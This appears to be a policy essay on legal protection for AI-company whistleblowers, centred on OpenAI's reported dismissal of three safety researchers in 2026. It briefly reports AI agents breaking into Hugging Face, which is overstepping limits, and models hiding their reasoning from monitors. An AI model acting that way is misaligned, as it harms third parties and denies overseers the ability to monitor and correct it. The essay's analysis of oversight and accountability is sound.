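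On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They said they had acted within the company's working norms and had discussed their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, to set out clearly how staff may work with safety organisations, and to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors.

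OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

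Wang says OpenAI dismissed her over access to an inbox, but a company spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. Korbak and Balesni say their managers cited the disappearing messages. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved Signal for work, but that its use was not the only reason. OpenAI has not disclosed the other reasons.

### What no outsider can check

The messages would be the best evidence, but some may no longer exist. Any that have been deleted can't help Korbak and Balesni clear themselves or help OpenAI show a leak. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the researchers say they have no written explanation they could publish. METR declined to comment to NPR. It has since hired Greenblatt, so it would not be a disinterested witness.

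The circumstances don't settle much either. OpenAI's dismissal of three outspoken critics on the same day looks suspicious, but a leak investigation would also be likely to start by questioning staff who deal with outside researchers. OpenAI had tolerated their public criticism, which makes it less likely that it dismissed them for criticism alone, but it may still have objected to their contact with METR. Its stated agreement with their recommendations is also weak evidence because, as thezvi points out, OpenAI would claim to support the recommendations even if it did not. He accepts that it may have good legal, ethical and practical reasons for saying so little about the case.

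In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and claimed that he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. He also says that OpenAI told him exactly which action he was dismissed for. Outsiders could at least argue about whether sharing such a document deserved dismissal, whereas in the 2026 case they don't know what document or message OpenAI has in mind.

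On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. The deadline was 13 November, and no answer is publicly known. The members could not compel one, but Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*.

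By early December, none of the three researchers was publicly known to have sued or settled. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in mid-November. In his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit is about OpenAI's models and public statements, so a court could decide it without examining why the researchers lost their jobs.

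In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argues that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face revealed a good deal that the public would not otherwise have known, but METR could write the report only because OpenAI gave it access. A later trial placed METR and Redwood researchers inside the company, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

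### What the federal bill and SB 53 would protect

S. 1792 is still a bill, so it could not have helped the three researchers, but SB 53 was already in force. The table applies both measures to what the researchers reportedly did and to what OpenAI suspected them of doing, which they deny. It assumes that each of them is a covered employee under SB 53. This is likely for Korbak and Balesni, who studied how to catch models that misbehave, but less certain for Wang, because her duties as a programme manager are not public.

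| Communication | S. 1792 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a senior executive that new models may hide their reasoning | Possibly protected | Possibly protected, if the danger is catastrophic |
| Telling colleagues that METR would get too little access | Probably not protected by itself | Probably not protected by itself |
| Messages to Greenblatt, with or without company secrets | Not protected | Not protected |
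| Giving confidential information to The Information (denied) | Not protected | Not protected |
| Posts on X and the July letter | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

The messages to Greenblatt are unprotected because neither law covers reports to an outside research group. METR (2026) published a guide to SB 53's whistleblower protections for AI companies' staff, but an employee who followed it could not make a protected report to METR itself. Korbak might argue that METR was temporarily working for OpenAI when it investigated the break-in, and that S. 1792 covers reports to anyone working for the company who can investigate a problem. OpenAI would reply that it brought METR in because METR was independent. Korbak's argument is weaker under SB 53, which requires a colleague who receives a report to be a covered employee.

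Korbak's point that talking to METR was his job could still matter. If OpenAI had authorised the conversations, he may not have broken its policy. But authorisation is different from legal protection, because OpenAI could withdraw it or say that it had authorised conversations on Slack but not on Signal.

The internal warnings are more likely to be protected under both laws. A general fear that future models will hide their reasoning would probably be too speculative, but by late August the researchers had something more definite. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's investigators had used the models' written reasoning to find out how. A researcher who warned that the next model would show less of its reasoning could point to a real attack that would have been harder to investigate without that reasoning. Under S. 1792, the researcher would also need a reasonable belief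 that OpenAI was failing to respond appropriately. The company could answer that it had published tests of how well it can monitor its models, and that its new monitors, when run on the records of the break-in, flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. SB 53 would require reasonable cause to expect a far worse incident than the one at Hugging Face.

The researchers' legal protection could therefore depend on whether OpenAI's stated reasons for dismissing them were pretexts. If OpenAI dismissed Balesni only for speaking too much to outside safety groups, as he says it told him, neither law would forbid that, even if he shared no secrets. But OpenAI might have broken SB 53 if it dismissed him even partly because of what he told an executive.

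California's general whistleblower law might also protect the internal warnings, because it covers employees who report suspected violations of state law to managers. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, which state law forbids. He sued six weeks after the dismissals, so the researchers could not have relied on his suit, but it is some evidence that a reasonable person could have thought weak monitoring was illegal.

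The 2024 letter would have protected more. If Redwood Research counts as an independent expert organisation and Balesni removed the secrets from his proposal, as he says he did, the letter's third principle would cover what he sent to Greenblatt. The dispute would then narrow to whether the version he shared still contained something confidential, which an independent reviewer who saw the document could probably settle.

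Two other OpenAI employees would have a simpler claim under the federal bill if the company had punished them, though nobody has reported that it did. According to Casar's letter, which relies on The New York Times, they told executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The answer they got was that testing could not slow down without delaying the models' release. The two employees had described a present weakness to people who could fix it, and the reply gave them grounds to believe the company was not responding appropriately.

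## The argument for protecting responsible warnings

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whether the researchers it dismissed in October 2026 had acted responsibly, but lawmakers still have to decide what the next employee may safely say. The case for protecting her, even when she can't show that anyone has broken a law, has five premises:

1. Staff at AI companies know of dangers that outsiders cannot see.
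2. Their employers have reasons to keep them quiet.
3. The law trails the technology, so some grave dangers are lawful.
4. Fear of retaliation suppresses warnings.
5. Protection brings out enough useful warnings to justify its costs.

Therefore the law should protect responsible warnings without requiring proof of illegality.

The signatories of the 2024 letter asserted the first four premises in some form but did not argue for the fifth, which is the hardest to establish. The third premise is needed to justify a right to warn in particular, because if every grave danger were already illegal, ordinary whistleblower law would protect the same employees.

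### What only insiders can see

Most research on who exposes corporate wrongdoing concerns fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, excluding those dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each fraud. Employees did so in 27 cases. The paper gives their share as 17%, apparently leaving out frauds that the companies disclosed themselves, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

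On this account, employees are good at detecting fraud because they learn about it in the course of ordinary work, while an outsider has to go looking for it. The San Francisco researcher found 8 failures in 100 because testing the filter was her job. A regulator would have to know that the filter existed and then ask for the right test.

But inside knowledge seems to matter less in the largest cases. Access to inside information raised the chance of detecting a fraud by 15 percentage points, and this advantage disappeared when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger settlements. They do not count Enron among the 27 employee cases because they credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal with exposing it.

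Outsiders might also learn the same facts from audits and incident reports, both of which Bommasani and colleagues recommend. An employee would then have to risk her job only for what these missed, which could be a good deal. Incident reporting mostly begins after something has gone wrong, and people often fail to file reports even when required to, for example about bad reactions to vaccines. Auditors can find problems earlier, but they depend on the company for access. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how much time and access outside testers had, and whether they were free to disclose what they found, because test results are hard to interpret otherwise. An employee can also tell auditors when they have tested the wrong version of a model. Better audits would leave fewer dangers that only staff know about, but some would remain.

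### Why a company might welcome bad news

A company has good reasons to listen to its staff, which counts against the second premise. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. They summarised an earlier draft, with data on over 900 companies, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They compared companies by how actively staff used the reporting system. One standard deviation more use, roughly the gap between an average company and a clearly active one, went with the following differences:

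| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Companies with more internal reports were not reported to regulators more often. One explanation is that managers who hear about problems early can fix them before anyone sues. But this is a correlation, and these companies were also older and more profitable, so good management could explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits.

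The same data also give some support to the second premise. Companies used their systems less if they had weaker corporate governance or if their accounts showed more signs that managers had adjusted earnings. Companies with a greater need for internal warnings may therefore be less likely to encourage them.

A company can also want to hear a warning but keep it from outsiders. If an AI company delays a release, it loses sales at once, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Saunders told senators that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in its testing, and that the incentive to develop quickly applied to the entire industry. He is a critic who had resigned, and OpenAI would dispute his account. But the premise is only that companies sometimes have a reason to silence their staff, and the exit agreements OpenAI used until 2024 show that at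 least one acted on such a reason.

### Dangers that no rule covers yet

In 1937 the American drug company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of a common medicine for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the drug's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The drug contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI models, recounts the episode as a warning about leaving safety tests to developers. A Massengill chemist worried about the missing test would have known of a grave danger, but no federal rule required the company to prove that the drug was safe.

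Instead of creating a right to warn, Congress could make the dangers in the story illegal. Under the approval system that *Certified Safe* proposes, a developer would need a regulator's permission before training a model above some threshold of computing power, and again before releasing it. The regulator would set requirements, and the developer would have to run experiments to show that the model met them. If one requirement set a maximum failure rate for the San Francisco researcher's filter, she might be able to rely on existing whistleblower law.

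This would help with dangers the regulator had thought of. But *Certified Safe* says the main difficulties with its own proposal include writing a complete list of requirements and finding reliable tests for them. Another is that a company might use a model internally without permission. A danger missing from the list would still break no law, and probably only the staff would have noticed it. Drug law had similar gaps. The 1938 act gave the regulator only 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress did not strengthen the law until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

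*Certified Safe* itself recommends stronger federal whistleblower protection for the industry. Regulation and a right to warn are therefore compatible, and a regulator could use reports of lawful dangers to decide which rules to write. As the rules improve, fewer employees will need a right to warn, and the right will be less of a burden on companies.

### The engineers who objected to the Challenger launch

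The best-known warning of this kind came from engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. In July 1985 the engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to a Thiokol vice-president that a failed joint could cause a catastrophe and kill people.

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected freezing weather for the launch of the shuttle Challenger the next morning. On a conference call that evening, Boisjoly and his colleagues told NASA managers that the cold might stop the rings from sealing. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. The engineers were arguing about a margin of safety and had no law to point to. Their evidence was incomplete. Hot gas had leaked badly past a seal at that coldest launch, but some had also leaked on a warm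 day.

NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' objections.

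McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission what had happened. Thiokol then moved McDonald to a lesser role and cut Boisjoly off from NASA. After the commission's chairman and members of Congress protested, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joints. Some colleagues shunned Boisjoly, who went on sick leave that summer and later left the company.

The case supports the first and third premises, since the engineers knew of a grave danger that involved no lawbreaking. It gives less support to the fourth, because fear did not stop them from warning their managers and NASA, and the company punished them mainly for their testimony after the accident. The warning failed because it never reached the people who made the final decision.

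A right to warn might not have helped that night. An engineer would have had to find a senior NASA official within hours and persuade him to overrule two sets of managers. It could have made more difference in the six months after Boisjoly's memo, when there was time to take the evidence outside Thiokol. Federal contractor law would now protect an engineer who reported such evidence to certain officials. But people remember this case because the engineers were right, and they rarely hear about mistaken objections that delay safe launches.

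### Fear of retaliation and the option to resign

Employees who report fraud often suffer for it. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82% of the employees who gave their names (about 14 of 17) said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. This group is small, but everyone in it had decided that speaking was worth the risk, so employees who expected worse treatment probably stayed silent and are missing from it.

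Changes in unemployment benefits provide better evidence that fear suppresses warnings. Higher benefits make dismissal less costly for workers, but do not by themselves make workplaces more dangerous. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in benefits. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were justified. The effects were concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely.

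Unemployment benefits make little difference to someone who earns $560,000 a year. A well-paid AI researcher can resign, live on savings and speak out, as William Saunders did when he testified to the Senate. The most experienced researchers can also find other work easily. For them the fourth premise is weaker than for a factory worker.

But resignation has drawbacks for the public as well. Saunders described OpenAI's security weaknesses in the past tense, and an engineer who has left can't check whether anyone has since fixed them. The company also loses an employee who might have noticed the next problem. Confidentiality agreements still apply after resignation, and unsold equity or a work visa can make even a well-paid researcher afraid to leave.

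Employment law can't protect employees from all the consequences of speaking out. The lawyer for a man who exposed fraud at Xerox, quoted by Dyck and colleagues, said that his client would never again get a job in corporate America. Beth Barnes recalled that the AI laboratories' informal power constrained her more than money did, which suggests the same problem. Few companies train the most capable models, so an employee who keeps her job but loses the trust of the other companies may still have damaged her career. The fourth premise therefore holds for many employees, but legal protection would not necessarily remove their fear.

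### Whether legal protection changes anything

Some evidence from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is discouraging. Employees exposed 18% of the frauds in the sample before the Act passed in 2002, and 13% afterwards. Dyck and colleagues suggest that the Act's job protection does little to make up for being ostracised, and is useless if the company goes bankrupt after the fraud comes out. But the comparison includes only a few employee cases and about two years under the new law. Auditors also became more active in the same period, so the employees' share could have fallen even if just as many employees came forward.

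Money seems to have had a larger effect. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Weak lawsuits were also less common in health care, which suggests that rewards don't mainly attract bad claims. But when a danger is legal, reporting it usually leads to no penalty that the whistleblower could share.

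Research on workplace accidents has found better results from legal protection. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied the court-made rule that lets employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. One state had adopted the rule by 1970, 15 by 1980 and 42 by 1990, so the economists could compare changes in injuries in states that had just adopted it with changes in states that had not. The rule reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11% to 13%, starting in the year after adoption. The national rate of fatal injuries fell by 41% between 1980 and 1994, and the spread of the rule explains about 14% of that fall, or nearly 6 of the 41 percentage points.

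Statutes against retaliation had a weaker and less consistent effect, except where employers faced heavy penalties for breaking them. Under the court-made rule, a jury can add very large punitive damages. By contrast, an employer who breaks section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act pays no fine. In a 1990 survey, fewer than 10% of OSHA inspectors said workers could definitely complain without fear. These findings strengthen the case for adding company fines to S. 1792, which offers only remedies for the employee.

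The accident study doesn't isolate the effect of protecting whistleblowers, because the rule also protected injured workers who claimed compensation. Those claims raise most employers' insurance premiums, which gives employers a separate reason to prevent accidents. The effect was also larger at unionised workplaces, where the union could help workers use their rights, and most AI researchers have no union. Employees also can't use a right they have never heard of, and Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblower programmes and doubt that anyone will investigate a tip.

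Protection can bring out more reports and still fail to reduce wrongdoing, as Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, found in a laboratory experiment. Participants played an employer who could misbehave, an employee who could report it and a prosecutor who could investigate. The employer gained by dismissing unproductive employees, so these employees had a reason to file an unfounded report if it would protect their jobs. The experiment compared several rules, including these:

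| Rule | Reporting of real misconduct | Unfounded reports | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Lowest | Not the main problem | The baseline |
| Protection for anyone who files a report | Higher | A substantial problem | Did not fall as predicted |
| Protection only if an investigation confirms the misconduct | Higher | Substantially fewer | Lower than when filing was enough |

When filing a report was enough for protection, prosecutors responded to reports less often because the reports were less informative. This eliminated the expected fall in misconduct. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, compares the second rule with Sarbanes-Oxley, which requires only a reasonable belief, and the third with German law at the time. Bigus and Momsen (2023), who reviewed the economics of whistleblowing, also warn that protection may encourage claims without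 merit.

A requirement of proof, which the experiment seems to favour, would be hard to apply to danger. Investigators can confirm that an employer committed fraud, but once a company has repaired a fault, they can't confirm that it would have caused an accident. The employee would then lose her protection because the company had acted on her warning. Investigators could instead check the evidence behind her report, for example by rerunning the 100 tests in the San Francisco case.

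Whether protection justifies its costs also depends on what is at stake. Suppose a regulator spends $100,000 on checking each extra report, and a valid report prevents $20 million of harm. The checks then break even if this share of the extra reports is valid:

$100,000 ÷ $20,000,000 = 1/200

If the harm prevented were only $1 million, 1 report in 10 would have to be valid. No study has measured the share of valid reports at AI companies, and the calculation leaves out leaks and public alarm. Still, it shows why the fifth premise is more plausible for grave dangers than for small ones, even if most reports turn out to be wrong.

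### From past fraud to future danger

Some of the fraud findings should carry over to AI, because employees learn about both fraud and AI safety problems through their work, and a manager can punish an unwelcome report about either.

A bigger difference is that fraud is easier to prove. It has usually begun before anyone reports it, and it leaves records. Dyck and colleagues could even check whom they had identified as the whistleblower against share prices, which fell by 20% on average over the two days around the disclosure. There is no comparable way to check a forecast that a model will cause a disaster. If nothing happens, the warning may have been wrong, the company may have acted on it, or everyone may have been lucky. Fraud also usually depends on concealment, while colleagues at an AI company may openly discuss a danger and honestly disagree about it.

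The accident studies are a closer match because they concern physical danger and measure injuries rather than the number of reports. But workplace hazards are usually familiar, and an inspector can often compare them with a written standard. The evidence therefore applies best to reports of present defects, such as a weak filter or access controls that engineers can bypass, and very little to an employee's prediction that AI will kill everyone.

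### California's cautious case for wider protection

The experts California's governor asked for advice did not go as far as the five premises. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that policymakers "may consider" protecting reports about more than violations of law, and took no position on any particular bill. They set out choices about who should be protected, what they may report and whom they may tell. They also asked how far existing law already applies, and noted that it generally protects public-sector employees better than private-sector ones, although private companies build most of the models.

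Protecting contractors and other outsiders would make companies more accountable, but companies might have to build additional reporting channels for them. A clear reporting procedure could make it safer to raise concerns, while also limiting the exposure of trade secrets and of details that attackers could use.

Bommasani and colleagues think companies could reveal much more before these conflicts become serious. A company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and it can give sensitive material to a government that stores it securely. They would also tell the public about general risks, but notify those who can fix a specific vulnerability before anyone publishes it. If they are right, many useful warnings would do little commercial harm.

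California's advice on scope deliberately left out enforcement and confidentiality agreements, though it described both as essential. Research on workplace accidents suggests that this omission matters a great deal, because statutes reduced injuries mainly where the penalties were strong. A legislature could follow California's advice and still pass a law that changes very little.

### How much depends on "responsible"

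The first four premises would still be true if employees were careless about whom they told and how much they revealed. Someone who publishes a model's weights, for example, may also know of a real danger, work for a secretive company and fear dismissal. The fifth premise holds only if warnings are responsible, because the harm they do depends heavily on who receives them and what they contain. The argument is therefore much stronger for reports to boards, regulators and legislators than for publishing confidential evidence.

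The word "responsible" can hide the hardest part of the argument, which is deciding which warnings qualify. Hardly anyone would object to protecting only the warnings that prove correct, but an employee can't know in advance whether hers will. If only warnings made within the company counted, the law would have limited the Challenger engineers to roughly what they did, which was to object internally, and the launch would still have gone ahead.

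A court should apply the reasonable belief test and ask whether an employee revealed more than the recipient needed. A statute should avoid the word "responsible", since OpenAI and the three researchers would each claim to have met that standard. If the statute named who may receive a warning and set clear rules about confidential material, an employee could find out before speaking whether the law protects her.

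## The risk of needless panic and other costs

People who object that a right to warn would cause needless panic often have several costs in mind. A mistaken report to a regulator can waste an inspector's week without frightening anyone. A leaked filter design can help criminals even if the public never hears about it. Critics also worry about damage to a company that did nothing wrong, distrust between safety staff and their colleagues, and misuse by employees who expect to be fired. A rule that prevents one of these may do nothing about the rest, so it makes sense to weigh them separately.

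### False alarms

Dangerous releases are probably much rarer than safe ones, so even careful staff may raise more false alarms than true ones. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose AI companies release 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Staff warn about 80% of the dangerous releases and 10% of the safe ones:

True warnings: 80% × 10 = 8

False warnings: 10% × 190 = 19

Share of warnings that are right: 8 ÷ 27 ≈ 30%

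About 7 in 10 warnings are wrong, although staff correctly raised no alarm about 90% of the safe releases. Now suppose independent experts review every warning in private, and pass on 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones:

True warnings passed on: 90% × 8 = 7.2

False warnings passed on: 10% × 19 = 1.9

Share that are right: 7.2 ÷ 9.1 ≈ 79%

If all 27 warnings go straight to the public instead, people hear 19 false alarms rather than about 2. They also hear all 8 true warnings, rather than the 7.2 that pass the review on average. If people responded to every warning equally, direct publication would catch slightly more dangers. But they may pay less attention when most warnings are wrong. Since 7.2 is 90% of 8, the review catches more dangers if people are less than 90% as likely to act on an unreviewed warning as on a reviewed one.

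The result also depends on how rare the danger is. If only 2 of the 200 releases are dangerous, about 7% of staff warnings are right, and the review raises that to only 42%. The example assumes that the experts finish before the release.

Research on weather warnings is mixed on whether people stop listening after false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's *Crying Wolf* (1998), a study of hurricane evacuations in South Carolina, found that an earlier false alarm made little difference to most people's decisions about whether to evacuate. Both papers concern official forecasts of a familiar danger, and residents can see whether the storm arrived. An AI company,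 however, can call an employee's warning false because nothing went wrong, even if its engineers prevented the harm by fixing the fault.

A false alarm can also hurt a company that behaved well. Suppose the San Francisco researcher, misled by a faulty script, tells a newspaper that the filter failed in 8 of 100 tests when the true figure is 1. A hospital cancels its contract the next day, and a correction a week later doesn't win it back. If the law protected reports to newspapers, she would still keep her job under a reasonable belief test, and the company would lose the contract because of her honest mistake. This is unfair to the company, but if employees could lose their jobs over any honest mistake, many would keep quiet. The company is also usually better placed to catch the error because it holds the full records. If she had gone to her manager first, a colleague might have found the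 faulty script in an afternoon.

### Trust between safety staff and their colleagues

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made the argument about trust in a public reply to the signatories of the 2024 letter, and thezvi quotes the reply at length. He accepted that some whistleblower protection has to exist, and thought it would have been enough to ask for freedom to discuss risk without revealing confidential material. He objected to protecting confidential disclosures, which he said would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will, based on their own judgement".

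According to Achiam, the leaders of AI laboratories had long allowed and even supported their staff in talking openly about the danger of advanced AI, as long as nobody shared confidential information. He feared that the letter would upset this arrangement, and that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to meetings if those staff might later wreck a launch or criticise it in public. This is a serious objection, because the San Francisco researcher can test a filter only if somebody tells her it exists. If colleagues hide their plans from the people most likely to notice a danger, a right to warn could mean that staff notice and report fewer dangers.

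Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. Her colleagues had asked her to raise ethical concerns in discussions about launches, knowing she might delay or stop a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence against the fear that nobody will invite a person who might say no, but it doesn't show what would happen if colleagues thought she might also take what she heard outside the company.

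The charge of "carte blanche" is only partly fair, because under the letter's fourth principle, which VentureBeat reprinted in full, employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. But a company that accepted the principle before building such a process would have given its staff nearly the freedom Achiam described.

thezvi thought that Achiam exaggerated, but that the fourth principle still went too far and would do more harm than good if companies fully adopted it. He separated dismissal from loss of equity and from a lawsuit for damages, and thought it highly reasonable to ask that companies at least not sue or blacklist employees who sound the alarm. This distinction deals with part of the trust problem. A team that no longer trusts a colleague with secrets has some reason not to work with her, but that does not justify ruining her financially.

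thezvi also doubted that confidentiality was the only limit on what OpenAI's staff could say, since those who spoke in public seemed to hold back. The dismissals of October 2026 fit Achiam's description if OpenAI's account is true, because the company had put up with the three researchers' public alarm and says it dismissed them over sensitive information. If their account is true, the arrangement was less generous than he believed.

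His objection applies much less to S. 1792, which covers reports to managers, officials and Congress but not to the press. Some colleagues may still be wary of a person who might write to the Attorney General, but they have less to fear from that person than from someone who might publish their internal messages.

### Leaks to rivals and hostile states

OpenAI answered the 2024 letter partly on security grounds. According to Android Authority (2024), the company said it valued open discussion but worried that disclosures could reach "bad actors" who would misuse its technology and harm America's lead in AI. In a later account of its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI said the technology matters to US national security, so employees still may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure.

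An employee sometimes can't remove the secrets from a warning, because the danger and the secret are the same fact. For example, one technique reportedly made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but hid more of its thinking. An employee who warned the public about the technique would also be telling competitors that it works. A foreign laboratory might learn more from that one fact than from pages of test results, and the employee may misjudge what a rival already knows.

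Security can also be a reason to protect a warning. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he shared a memo with OpenAI's board that urged the company to guard its model weights and research secrets against espionage. By his account, which thezvi summarises, the personnel department gave him an official warning for sharing it. A company that punishes an employee for such a report may keep the memo secret but leave the weights easy to steal.

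Under a legal limit on detail, the employee could describe the weakness to the public but could give the technical evidence only to an official who can store it safely. Outsiders would then have little to check, a complaint Platformer made about the 2024 letter.

### Employees who expect dismissal

Suppose an engineer gets a bad performance review and expects to lose his job. He looks for a safety fault, finds a minor one and reports it as a grave danger, hoping his employer will be afraid to dismiss him. The burden of proof in S. 1792 would help him if his report was protected and contributed to his dismissal. Some participants in Mechtenberg and colleagues' laboratory experiment used reports in much the same way.

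A requirement of reasonable belief denies the engineer protection if he invents the fault or knows it is trivial, but not if he reports a real danger only to save his job. Protecting that report is probably right, since the public benefits from the repair whatever his motive. The company's best defence is a dated record of his poor work. If managers had decided to dismiss him before he made the report, it can't have contributed to their decision.

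In a dispute, outsiders may be unable to tell which side is abusing the rules. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues stress how hard it is to prove retaliation in such a case. An employer with good grounds for dismissing someone who has recently given a warning has similar difficulty proving that it did not retaliate.

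Paying whistleblowers would add another motive for weak reports. A bill before the New York City Council would give them a share of the fines and penalties that follow reported violations by AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*. Since the whistleblower gets nothing unless the company pays, an invented report would rarely earn any money, and neither would most accurate reports of dangers that break no law.

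### What "panic" means

In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli described panic as acute fear in which people lose control of themselves and flee without regard for others. He and later disaster researchers found that such panic is rare, even in fires and earthquakes. Lee Clarke, in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), argued that people in disasters are much more likely to help one another, including strangers. He criticised planners for sometimes treating the public's reaction as more dangerous than the threat itself.

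This research undermines the assumption that officials should keep bad news from people for their own good. It doesn't fully apply to AI, because most of it concerns dangers that people could see or feel. People who hear that AI may kill everyone within ten years have nowhere to flee, but the warning could cause lasting anxiety, lead investors to sell in a rush, or lead legislators to pass a bad law because they feel they must do something.

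### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. In posts on X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that both men also said current models could not cause extinction. Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views by 11 September, according to Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.

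Allies of the Trump administration and the technology industry suggested that safety groups had planned Coxon's resignation with him to win favourable regulation. Coxon said he had consulted others who had left AI companies, but that the decision was his own. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his equity vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. This makes a financial motive less likely.

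The episode does illustrate the risk of unfairness to a company. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His complaint was about the race and the pressure it would create. Millions of people who saw only the posts may have imagined something worse, and a company can hardly disprove such a general accusation. Achiam's worry about trust also applies. Coxon is not known to have disclosed any technical secrets, but he told journalists that his colleagues privately called the next year or two "crunch time", and some of them may now speak less freely in private.

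The public reaction was strong. *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, uses the word "panic". It describes two parents questioning a congressman at a field hockey game, worried members of a Bible study group in Miami, and a more than tenfold rise in readers of the Wikipedia article on existential risk from AI. Donors gave money to a safety non-profit, including one who gave $40,000. A company that sells software to medical device makers decided to review all its risk-management systems. These people were frightened, or at least curious, but they mostly looked for information or took precautions.

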